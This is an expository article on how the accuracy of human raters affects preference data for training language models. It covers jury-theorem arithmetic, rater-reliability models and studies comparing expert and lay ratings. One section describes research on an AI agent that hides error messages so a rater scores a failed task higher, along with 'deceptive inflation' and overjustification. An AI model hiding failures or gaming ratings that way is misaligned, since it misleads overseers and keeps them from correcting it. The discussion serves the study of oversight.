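Projects that collect several ratings for each comparison rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voters who choose between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, independently of the others. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises toward one if that probability is above one half, and falls toward zero if it is below.

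The earlier figure of 84%, for five raters who are each right 70% of the time, is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (30.9%), exactly four (36.0%) and all five (16.8%). If each is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives about 32%, so the majority vote is right less often than a single rater.

| Raters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
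|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 59% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% | 15% |

A rater who knows nothing and guesses is right half the time. To do worse, a rater has to follow a clue that points to the wrong answer, such as the polish of Answer A in the apixaban example.

Polish can be a useful clue to accuracy. If the more polished answer is also the more accurate one in 70% of comparisons, a rater who always picks the more polished answer is right 70% of the time and looks like one of Condorcet's competent voters. But that rater is wrong every time on the other 30%. Training on such ratings also makes a language model's answers more polished whether or not they are correct, so polish becomes a weaker clue to accuracy.

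Shared misconceptions violate the independence assumption too. Suppose each rater is right 85% of the time on 80% of comparisons, but only 10% of the time on the other 20% because of a common false belief, such as that painkillers sold without a prescription are safe to take with anything. Each rater's average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is now right about 78% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their errors were independent. Adding raters cannot raise this above 80%.

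The shared misconception increases the error rate of unanimous votes far more. If the five raters were independent and each right 70% of the time, only about 1.4% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with a quarter when they share the misconception. A project that keeps only unanimous comparisons to get clean data would keep these errors and discard many harmless disagreements.

### A separate reliability for each rater

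Condorcet assumes that all voters are equally accurate. A company could do better by giving more weight to the more accurate raters, if it knew who they were. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records without knowing the true answers.

Each rater's accuracy can be estimated from how often the raters agree, even when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose three raters judge the same large set of comparisons, make their mistakes independently, and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the 90% and 80% raters agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. The 90% and 60% raters agree on 58%, and the 80% and 60% raters on 56%. Someone who knew only these three agreement rates could work backwards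 to the accuracies.

Raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% produce the same three agreement rates as raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. The labels alone cannot distinguish a mostly right group from its mostly wrong mirror image, so the method has to assume that most raters beat chance. This is a serious limitation when raters judge answers outside their expertise.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) describe the usual procedure in *Learning From Crowds*. They developed it for radiologists judging whether a suspicious spot on a scan is cancer. It first treats the majority vote as the truth. It then scores each rater against that truth, re-estimates the truth with more weight on the high scorers, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. If a rater is equally accurate on spots that are cancer and spots that are not, their vote gets a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)),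 where *a* is their estimated accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. A rater who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94 and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41, so one 95% rater outweighs seven 60% raters who all vote the other way.

Crowd-BT, introduced by Chen, Bennett and colleagues in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), combines the Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability η for each rater, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. This is the flip formula with a separate noise rate, 1 − η, for each rater. A rater with η near 1 counts fully. A rater with η near 0.5 is choosing nearly at random, so their votes have almost no effect. A rater with η near 0 is wrong almost every time, because they are malicious or "poorly informed", and Crowd-BT treats each of their votes as support for the other answer. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate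 for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes Crowd-BT among its baselines, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also estimates a quality for each rater.

Whether such a method keeps a lone expert from being outvoted depends on the kind of mistakes the other raters make. Take four generalists and a pharmacist who is right on 95% of medical comparisons. If each generalist is right 60% of the time and they err independently, any two generalists agree on 52% of comparisons, and each agrees with the pharmacist on 59%. Given enough comparisons, the method uses this difference, which a simple majority vote ignores, to give the pharmacist's vote more weight than the other four combined.

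Suppose instead that all four generalists follow layout, and that layout favors the wrong answer in 60% of these medical comparisons. The generalists always agree with each other, and they agree with the pharmacist on about 41% of comparisons. The procedure starts from the majority vote, so it scores the generalists as nearly perfect and the pharmacist as slightly worse than chance. Crowd-BT would then count the pharmacist's preference for Answer B as weak evidence for Answer A.

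Raykar and colleagues warned that majority voting favours novices who give the same wrong label over the one true expert, but their method still starts from that vote. Chen and colleagues start by assuming that every rater is reliable. For cases where bad raters outnumber good ones, which they expect to be rare, they recommend using known answers supplied by experts. If no expert is available, they suggest treating a comparison as known when more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. With a common medical misconception, this rule would make the error the standard for grading the other raters.

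The word "reliable" causes some confusion here. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016), which combines Dawid and Skene's approach with Bradley–Terry, notes that a fully reliable worker in its model need not always give the correct answer. Such a worker follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and when the method has to learn those probabilities from the workers themselves, reliability can mean little more than voting like the others.

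A single reliability score for each person is also too crude for specialists. If only a tenth of the pharmacist's tasks are medical and they are right 60% of the time on the others, their overall accuracy is 63.5% and their weight falls from 2.94 to 0.55. Two ordinary generalists can then outvote them on a drug dose. Raykar and colleagues concede that the assumption of constant skill is "not entirely true" even among radiologists, some of whom are better at finding particular kinds of lesion. Their method lets the user enter a prior belief that a certain rater is good. A company could use this to give its pharmacists more weight on medical prompts, but it would have to know who they are, because the labels don't contain that information.

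### Raters who see only part of what matters

Error rates measure how often raters are wrong but not what a language model learns from their mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a model learns when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains no errors, the rater has to guess whether the installation worked, and an optimistic rater scores an agent that hid its failure higher than one that showed it.

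In the formal model, the rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the agent's behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks (*J*<sub>obs</sub> in Lang and colleagues' notation) instead of the behaviour's true value (*J*).

The same reasoning applies to a dose that a rater can read but not check. Suppose a correct dose is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and nothing else about the answer counts. A generalist rater thinks that a confident answer has the right dose with probability 0.9 and a hesitant one with probability 0.6, so they give confident answers 9 points and hesitant ones 6, whatever the doses are. They overestimate answer A, which is confident and wrong, by 9 points and underestimate answer B, which is hesitant and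 right, by 4. Training therefore moves the language model towards A's style. The reward does not favour correct doses, because a confident answer with the correct dose would also have scored 9.

Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of training can go wrong in only two ways. The gap between apparent and true value is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

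When the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is best, the one that looks best has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J*, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means that the rater overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. The paper calls the rise in overestimation deceptive inflation, a definition that doesn't require an intention to deceive. When reducing underestimation lowers *J*, the paper calls it overjustification, as with a doctoral student who spends a whole supervision meeting proving that they worked last week and leaves no time to plan the next week. A chatbot would do the same if it padded a simple dosing answer with pages of pharmacology to win over a sceptical rater.

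Telling raters to be more suspicious does not solve the problem by itself. In the software example, suspecting hidden errors removes the incentive to hide them, but a rater who distrusts every short log can end up rewarding long, useless ones.

### Interpreting a rating through the rater's beliefs

If a company knew what its raters believed about an answer, it could perhaps correct for those beliefs. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought the answer contained instead of what it did contain. Their framework explicitly includes raters who see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof they can't follow.

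The apixaban numbers show how this could work. Let *x* be the value that the rater places on a correct dose and *y* the value they place on a wrong one. The company knows that the rater gave confident answers 9 points and hesitant ones 6, and it also knows the beliefs behind those scores, 0.9 and 0.6. Then

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6x + 0.4y = 6$$

and the only solution is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. The rater never identified a single wrong dose, yet their scores reveal that they care about correct ones. The company can now reward answers for having the right dose rather than for sounding sure.

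If the rater trusts all answers equally, at 0.9, there is only one equation. It is satisfied by *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, by *x* = *y* = 9, where it doesn't matter whether doses are right, and by *x* = 8 and *y* = 18, where wrong doses are better. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity, and show that in some situations it persists even with unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs.

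Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a rater scores four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The scores are then compatible with a rater who likes security holes. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the rater spots the hole, removes the ambiguity, even though the rater still misses the other one. Raters can therefore miss some errors as long as they sometimes catch each kind. By that standard, ratings from people who never recognise a dosing error cannot teach a reward model that dosing errors are bad. Adding a modest number of ratings from pharmacists might, provided that pharmacists and generalists want the same thing from an answer.

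The rater's beliefs are hard to obtain. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest that a very capable AI model could supply both these beliefs and the answer's actual content. The model's internal representation of an answer would stand for the actual content. To imitate the rater, developers could prompt the same model to think "like a typical human evaluator", or use an earlier, less capable version that might share the rater's blind spots. They could then fit the ratings to the imitation and apply the result to the full representation. Lang and Forré call the imitation step the most speculative part, because a model can imitate a person in its output while representing something else internally. The scheme also requires a model that already represents the correct dose, which is part of what developers were using the ratings to teach.

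Small simulations are somewhat encouraging. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the training, the simulated agent chose the best action in three of four test cases, while an agent trained with ordinary RLHF did so in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck. The rater was also simulated, using a formula whose beliefs they had written themselves.

Notes are a much easier way to learn about raters' beliefs. If a rater writes "I couldn't check the dose," the company can infer that the correctness score reflects a guess about the source, not an assessment of the content. The note doesn't give a probability such as 0.9, but the company could at least assign different noise rates to ratings with and without notes.

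Raters' preferences depend on their beliefs about the AI as well as their beliefs about the answer. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) found that participants' beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred, and that simple interventions could shift those beliefs. If this carries over to chatbots, raters who trust them on medicine may judge a confidently stated dose of apixaban more leniently than raters who don't, even though both groups know equally little about the drug.

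### What the mathematics takes for granted

Condorcet's theorem and the reliability models assume that every comparison has a correct answer. Liu and colleagues point out that preference tasks typically have none. The cardiology label mixes fact with taste. If a rater prefers A for its tone but admits that they can't judge the dose, it is unclear whether the label can be called wrong, and so what *e* would measure.

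The models also assume that raters are more consistent than people are. A rater with five minutes for each task may check the dose on Monday morning and stop checking by Friday, but most of the models assign that person a single error rate. The assumption that raters' answers are independent is also a convenience. Raykar and colleagues say it isn't true in general, because nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their correct answers cluster. Misconceptions make wrong answers cluster too. Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose according to a formula based on expected value. They describe this assumption as false in practice but optimistic, since they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

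The most important numbers in these models have to be measured. A generalist's average accuracy isn't enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on whether accuracy falls below one half on particular kinds of comparison and on how often raters make the same mistake. In the cases above, the majority vote of five raters who are each right 70% of the time might be right 84%, 78% or 70% of the time. Only comparing their judgments with specialists' could show which figure is closest for questions about drug doses.

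## Comparisons of expert and non-expert ratings

Researchers compared lay raters with experts long before chatbots existed. They have used "expert" to mean a professional translator, a researcher who studies summaries or a trained counsellor, among others. Most of the comparisons lack an answer key, so when lay raters and experts disagree, the lay raters aren't necessarily wrong.

### Headlines and search results

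Early evidence suggested that using lay raters could save money. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?*, gave lay workers simple language tasks that experts had already labelled, such as rating the emotion in a news headline. They treated the experts' labels as correct and found that a few pooled lay labels could match an expert. Condorcet's theorem predicts this when each worker beats chance and their mistakes are mostly unrelated. But the workers lacked only training, since any fluent reader has the knowledge to tell that a headline is sad.

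Search results are harder to rate, because people search for things that most raters don't understand. In *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (2008), Google researchers compared generalists' ratings of search results with specialists'. For queries that required a lot of expertise, the generalists' ratings were shallow and inaccurate, judged against the specialists'. The generalists disagreed about what a query meant significantly more often than the specialists did, and often seemed to "give up" and check whether the page contained the same words as the query. They did better when a specialist had first described what the searcher was looking for.

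Google therefore had evidence of the problem sixteen years before it told Gemini's raters not to skip specialist prompts. Relevance is also easier to judge than correctness, since a generalist can see that a page is about apixaban without knowing whether the dose it lists is correct.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

A passage can be translated correctly in more than one way, but someone who knows both languages can check whether a translation keeps the original meaning. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. Six professionals per language pair rated translations of 1,418 passages from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each passage had ten translations, some written by human translators.

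In the competition, crowd workers had ranked one human translation from Chinese last of nine. The professionals, who marked every error they found, ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation. This reversal exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the crowd workers had compared each version with an English reference translation and not with the Chinese original, so a good translation that was worded differently could be rated lower.

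Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which crowd workers and a separate group of six professionals saw the original and used the same scale from 0 to 6. Some of the results for Chinese to English were:

| Translation | Crowd workers' score (rank of 10) | Professionals' score (rank of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
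| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The professionals saw a clear gap between the human and machine translations, but the crowd workers did not. Random error probably explains part of this difference, because the crowd workers' scores for eight of the ten translations lay within 0.12 points of each other, and each passage got one crowd rating but three professional ones. Chance doesn't explain the crowd workers' higher scores, which averaged about 5.0 across the ten translations, compared with about 4.0 for the professionals. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes the same leniency in an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little.

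Leniency alone wouldn't change a ranking, because it raises every score, but a shared preference would. For the German set, linguists had reworded an existing human translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked the result third, above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth, below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. A generalist with the same habit might prefer the apixaban answer that most resembles the first search result.

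Preferences from non-expert raters can mislead a whole field. In 2018, Hassan and co-authors claimed that machines had matched human translators on Chinese news. *Attaining the Unattainable?* points out that they relied on "bilingual crowd workers". Professionals could still distinguish machine translations from human ones in 2020.

The professional raters also differed in strictness. On the Chinese set, the most lenient of the six recorded 29% less error than the average, and the strictest recorded 26% more. Freitag and colleagues assigned every system's version of a document to the same rater, so that a strict rater would not put one system at a disadvantage.

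### Experts and crowd workers on chatbot answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and non-expert ratings on the kind of data that companies use to train chatbots. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened domain experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The dataset records which answer the raters preferred, so no choice is marked as correct.

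The two experts who rated each comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Two raters who disagree have no majority, so assigning a single expert label to those comparisons requires an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements. Jha avoided this by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The experts' label still differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these comparisons. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group chose a winner while the other called a tie on 14.4%.

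Unanimous comparisons are easier than average. Suppose each of the four raters has a 90% chance of choosing answer A on an easy comparison and a 60% chance on a hard one, with no ties. Both pairs will be unanimous on 67% of the easy comparisons but only 27% of the hard ones, so keeping only the comparisons where both pairs are unanimous removes most of the hard ones. Reversals are also more common on hard comparisons. Among the comparisons kept, the two pairs choose opposite answers on about 2% of the easy ones and 43% of the hard ones.

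For this reason Jha calls 9.2% a floor. It is the least the groups would disagree if each had a firm view on every comparison, which they don't. The same reversals, about 265 of them, are 2.5% of the whole dataset. Jha's highest estimate, 29.8%, comes from a rule that resolved every split in favor of A over B, and B over a tie. If one expert chose A and the other chose B, the rule recorded the experts' choice as A, and then counted a reversal if both crowd workers chose B.

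The 9.2% can't be attributed to expertise without a baseline, because two pairs of equally skilled raters would also contradict each other sometimes. If all four raters independently had an 82% chance of picking the same winner, both pairs would be unanimous on 49.7% of comparisons and would name opposite winners on 4.4%. The pairs would then contradict each other in about 9% of the comparisons where both were unanimous, even with no difference between experts and crowd workers. Real comparisons vary in difficulty and include ties, so this calculation doesn't show that the groups were equally good. One suitable baseline would be how often one pair of crowd workers contradicts another pair, but this can't be calculated from MultiPref, which has only two crowd workers per comparison.

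Jha found a similar pattern in a second dataset, MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that includes 292 cases judged by both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. In the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group would be considered lay, yet they chose opposite winners almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

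Jha sorted the MultiPref comparisons by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. The experts' and crowd's labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51.4% of those between widely separated ones, so similarity in model quality doesn't explain the disagreement. The quality gap is only a rough measure of difficulty, though, because a strong model can still write a worse answer to a particular prompt.

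### Whether the choice of raters changes a ranking

Despite that disagreement, experts and non-experts ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. The order of MT-Bench's six models didn't change either. A company that only wants to know which model is best might conclude that it can hire the cheapest raters.

Jha shows why that would be rash. Replacing the experts with the crowd changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two adjacent models swap places when the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping. The gaps in the MultiPref ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so all but the first were below that threshold. The pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance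 of swapping but did not. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples.

More models in the same range means smaller gaps:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours (percentage points) | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 99.97% |

These figures assume evenly spaced models whose win rates shift independently and roughly follow a normal distribution. Jha had only six models to test those assumptions on. A single swap between two nearly equal models in a list of twenty matters little to most readers, but it matters a lot to a company choosing between two versions of its own model, which may well be less than a point apart.

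Jha suspects that any method that uses labels one at a time, including reward-model training, is more exposed than a ranking, but did not train a reward model to test this.

Few datasets allow this kind of check. Jha tried two more but could use neither. In PRISM, no two people rated the same item. HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset related to the NVIDIA one, contains merged scores with no record of who gave them.

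### How often experts agree with each other

Experts also disagree often outside MultiPref. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) recruited five people with advanced degrees, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to rank long research reports written by AI tools on computer-science questions. They spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports, compared with the five minutes per task that one GlobalLogic subcontractor allowed. Two experts agreed on which report was better, or that the reports were tied, only 55% of the time.

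The experts wanted different things from a report. One cared most about whether it stayed on topic and covered what it should, and another about whether its citations supported its claims.

Expertise also comes in degrees. Hwang and colleagues had experts judge reports on questions in or near their field, and reports on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The experts then saw cases where an AI rater had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. In both settings, they stood by their judgment about 15–17% of the time. When they didn't, those working near their field were more likely to adopt the AI's verdict, while those judging reports on their own questions tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. A cardiologist rating an answer about kidney disease may be working only near their field, even if the company's records list a doctor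 rating a medical prompt.

Some material is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject-matter experts sorted 20 texts using fixed rules. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the ten texts that AI models labelled most consistently, but 60% of the time on the ten where the models disagreed most. Agreement among attentive non-experts fell by a similar amount. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experts and non-experts often find the same items difficult.

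Specialists are still just as useful for the apixaban question. Two pharmacists might disagree about which answer reads better, but the correct dose is in the prescribing information. Specialists are most useful when a comparison depends on a fact that most people don't know, and averages over thousands of mixed prompts hide those cases.

### Medical advice

Lay participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) couldn't reliably tell AI-written medical answers from doctors'. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about equal to the doctors' for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

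Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a more reassuring result in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the exchanges gave inaccurate advice, and the other ten were accurate. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale, a large effect.

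| Type of advice | Rated accurate | Neutral | Rated inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (10 exchanges) | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Inaccurate (5 exchanges) | 23% | 19% | 58% |

People accepted wrong answers as correct 23% of the time. This false positive rate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for headaches with disturbed vision. Another 19% of the ratings for inaccurate advice were neutral. On a scale with no zero, like NVIDIA's, those people would have had to choose a positive or negative rating.

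The topics probably explain much of the participants' success. Most adults have had heartburn and know that chest pain can be an emergency, so they could compare the advice with what they already knew. Very few know that some patients over 80 need half the usual dose of apixaban. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician, and participants could have learned from earlier exchanges.

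Both studies tested lay participants, whereas paid raters have instructions, practice and often permission to search the web, so they may do better than these figures suggest. But paid raters also compare answers from a capable model, whose mistakes tend to be subtler than bad advice about heartburn.

### Emotional support

Lay raters and experts differ in more than knowledge. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people who had vented or asked for advice on Reddit. For each post, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote one reply with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The friend replies were more likely to endorse the user's account, for example by agreeing that a sister had behaved selfishly. The therapist replies more often offered another way of seeing the situation, which the study calls reframing. Both kinds were more soothing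 than the replies written without special instructions.

Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme judged 60 replies. Ninety-four lay participants judged the same 60 and 30 others, with about three participants per reply. Both groups marked whether each of nine behaviours was present. Chi and colleagues grouped the behaviours into three types and treated the trained raters' judgements as correct where both raters agreed.

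| Type of behaviour | Lay majority noticed it when present | Lay majority correctly marked it absent | Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

The 60% for endorsement comes from only 18 of 30 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters' judgments are also an unreliable standard for endorsement, because they agreed only moderately about it. The averaged lay scores agreed with the averaged expert scores at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Averaging reduces the effect of individual differences, so this comparison slightly favors the lay raters, but it is hard to call them incompetent on this evidence.

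Individual lay raters barely agreed with each other about endorsement, with a reliability of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which looks like random error. Their majority verdict still leaned toward missing endorsements. It missed 40% of them, but wrongly reported an endorsement in only 14% of the cases without any.

The lay participants rated the three kinds of reply as almost equally helpful, at 2.73 out of 4 for the ordinary reply, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Training a model on those ratings alone would not discourage it from telling users that they were right about everyone. This is not always a fault, since a user who calls their sister selfish may be right, but a company could not tell from helpfulness scores how often the model does it.

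### Confident wording

Lay raters may miss errors because they lack knowledge, but whether their mistakes favour one kind of answer depends on what they base their judgments on instead. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested one likely basis, how confident the answer sounds. They had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautious and unsure. They also used instructions to vary how complex the language was.

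Three groups of crowd workers then rated 1,500 of these texts. One marked specific errors, another scored overall quality, and the third scored how assertive and complex the texts were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The wording might also have changed the actual number of errors, so Hosking and his co-authors carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves and used their results as the correct answers. The study's main weakness is that they aren't independent experts and knew what they were testing.

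Crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than Hosking and colleagues did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The crowd workers marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. So the crowd workers overlooked errors in confident prose and also seem to have taken caution as a sign of error.

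This is systematic error, and in the apixaban example it would favour the confident but wrong Answer A.

Crowd workers marked about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, although Hosking and colleagues found fewer errors in the complex ones. More assertive texts got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that raters were biased, since a model may well write more assertively when it has a good answer.

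Denecke and Gabarron found that tone barely affected how people judged medical advice, but their participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its phrasing was tentative, so they may hardly have noticed the difference in tone. The study also didn't vary tone independently of accuracy. Its result therefore conflicts with Hosking's less than it seems to. Hosking and colleagues isolated the effect of wording better, but they used models from 2023 and everyday subjects, so the size of the effect could be quite different for advice about a drug dose.

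### Scoring only the parts a rater understands

Google told raters without the relevant knowledge to score the parts they understood. This works only if raters' views of the content don't affect their scores for layout or tone, and vice versa.

Hosking and colleagues incidentally tested whether irrelevance affects how crowd workers judge factual accuracy. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers a text that the same model had written for a different prompt, which made it off topic but not necessarily false. The instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers correctly marked the text as irrelevant, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Their ratings for formatting, repetition and refusing to answer did not change.

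That is decent evidence for half of Google's position. People seem able to judge a simple, visible feature fairly, even in an answer they dislike. But their general impression affects how they rate qualities that take work to check, and accuracy is the hardest quality for a generalist to check in a medical answer. So a generalist's formatting score is probably usable, but their accuracy score may mostly reflect what they thought of the answer's other qualities.

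Generalists might judge formatting better than experts do. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose in an answer may be annoyed enough to give its neat headings a lower score. The error can't affect a generalist's score if the generalist doesn't know the dose is wrong. None of these studies tested this directly, which would require showing both kinds of rater two versions of the same answer that differed only in the dose.

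Evidence from news summaries is much less favourable. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 articles, one per article from each of 16 systems. Five crowd workers and three experts in summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

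| Quality | Crowd workers and experts | Each expert and the other two (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | 0.57 |

These crowd workers had the knowledge they needed, since the article contained everything required to check a summary's facts and judging fluency takes only a good command of English. But their scores for the four qualities moved together, as if they had formed one opinion of each summary and entered it four times. The average alpha between pairs of qualities was 0.45 for the crowd workers and 0.05 for the experts.

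The contrast is real but smaller than these numbers suggest. Alpha falls when raters use different parts of the scale, even if they rank the summaries similarly, and the experts gave 86% of the summaries the top score for fluency while the crowd workers spread their scores out. The experts' average of 0.05 is also low because positive and negative values cancel out. Ignoring the signs, it is 0.27. The experts' agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they corrected their scores. Before that round, the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.49, so a company choosing raters by agreement would have picked the crowd. Still, SummEval also found that the crowd's scores for the four qualities were highly correlated, so differences in how raters used the scale don't fully explain the contrast.

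Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, observed something similar when evaluators judged several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to distinguish between an answer's correctness, its relevance and whether its sources supported it. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. Oliveira and colleagues aimed to interpret how people judge errors, so their study is more useful as a description of this habit than as a measurement of it.

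The rating form may explain why Hosking's crowd workers distinguished between some qualities and SummEval's didn't. Hosking and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about particular faults, such as whether any item in a list appeared twice. SummEval asked for a score from 1 to 5 on abstractions like coherence. A generalist can judge whether an answer about apixaban uses headings as well as a cardiologist can. Judging how clear it is is harder, because a rater who doesn't know the word "contraindicated" may mark the answer down for using it. That lower score is useful if the company wants to know how clear an ordinary patient would find the answer, but not if it wants to know how clear a doctor would find it.

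The problem returns when raters give an overall score, even if they handle the separate scores carefully. Hosking and colleagues also compared overall quality scores for 900 texts with the errors that a different group had marked in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Some of that gap may come from the marking, because crowd workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and inconsistent marks make any effect look weaker. But these raters were free to weigh accuracy as heavily as they liked, whereas a generalist who follows Google's instruction exactly gives the dose no weight.

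## Training experiments with unreliable ratings

Comparing expert and non-expert ratings shows where they disagree, but only a training run can show how the non-experts' labels would affect a model. Some researchers have deliberately corrupted preference data and found that this did surprisingly little harm to the resulting model. Others trained a model on an imperfect reward and found that people became much worse at finding its mistakes.

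### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure the damage from a known error rate, researchers need labels that they can treat as correct. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) got these labels from a large reward model they had trained on public human preference data. A much smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, generated eight answers to each prompt. The reward model labeled the better answer in each of four pairs, and the researchers reversed a chosen share of the labels. They then trained the small model on these labels using DPO and counted how often the reward model scored its answers higher than those it gave before training.

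The experiments trained models on preference data with different shares of wrong labels, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for chatbot replies. Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, another ten points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse when 50% were wrong.

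The earlier formula for random flips may explain why the curve bends. It implies that 30% noise wastes about five-sixths of a dataset and 40% noise wastes 96%. If most of the improvement comes from the first few thousand labels, only the larger loss matters much.

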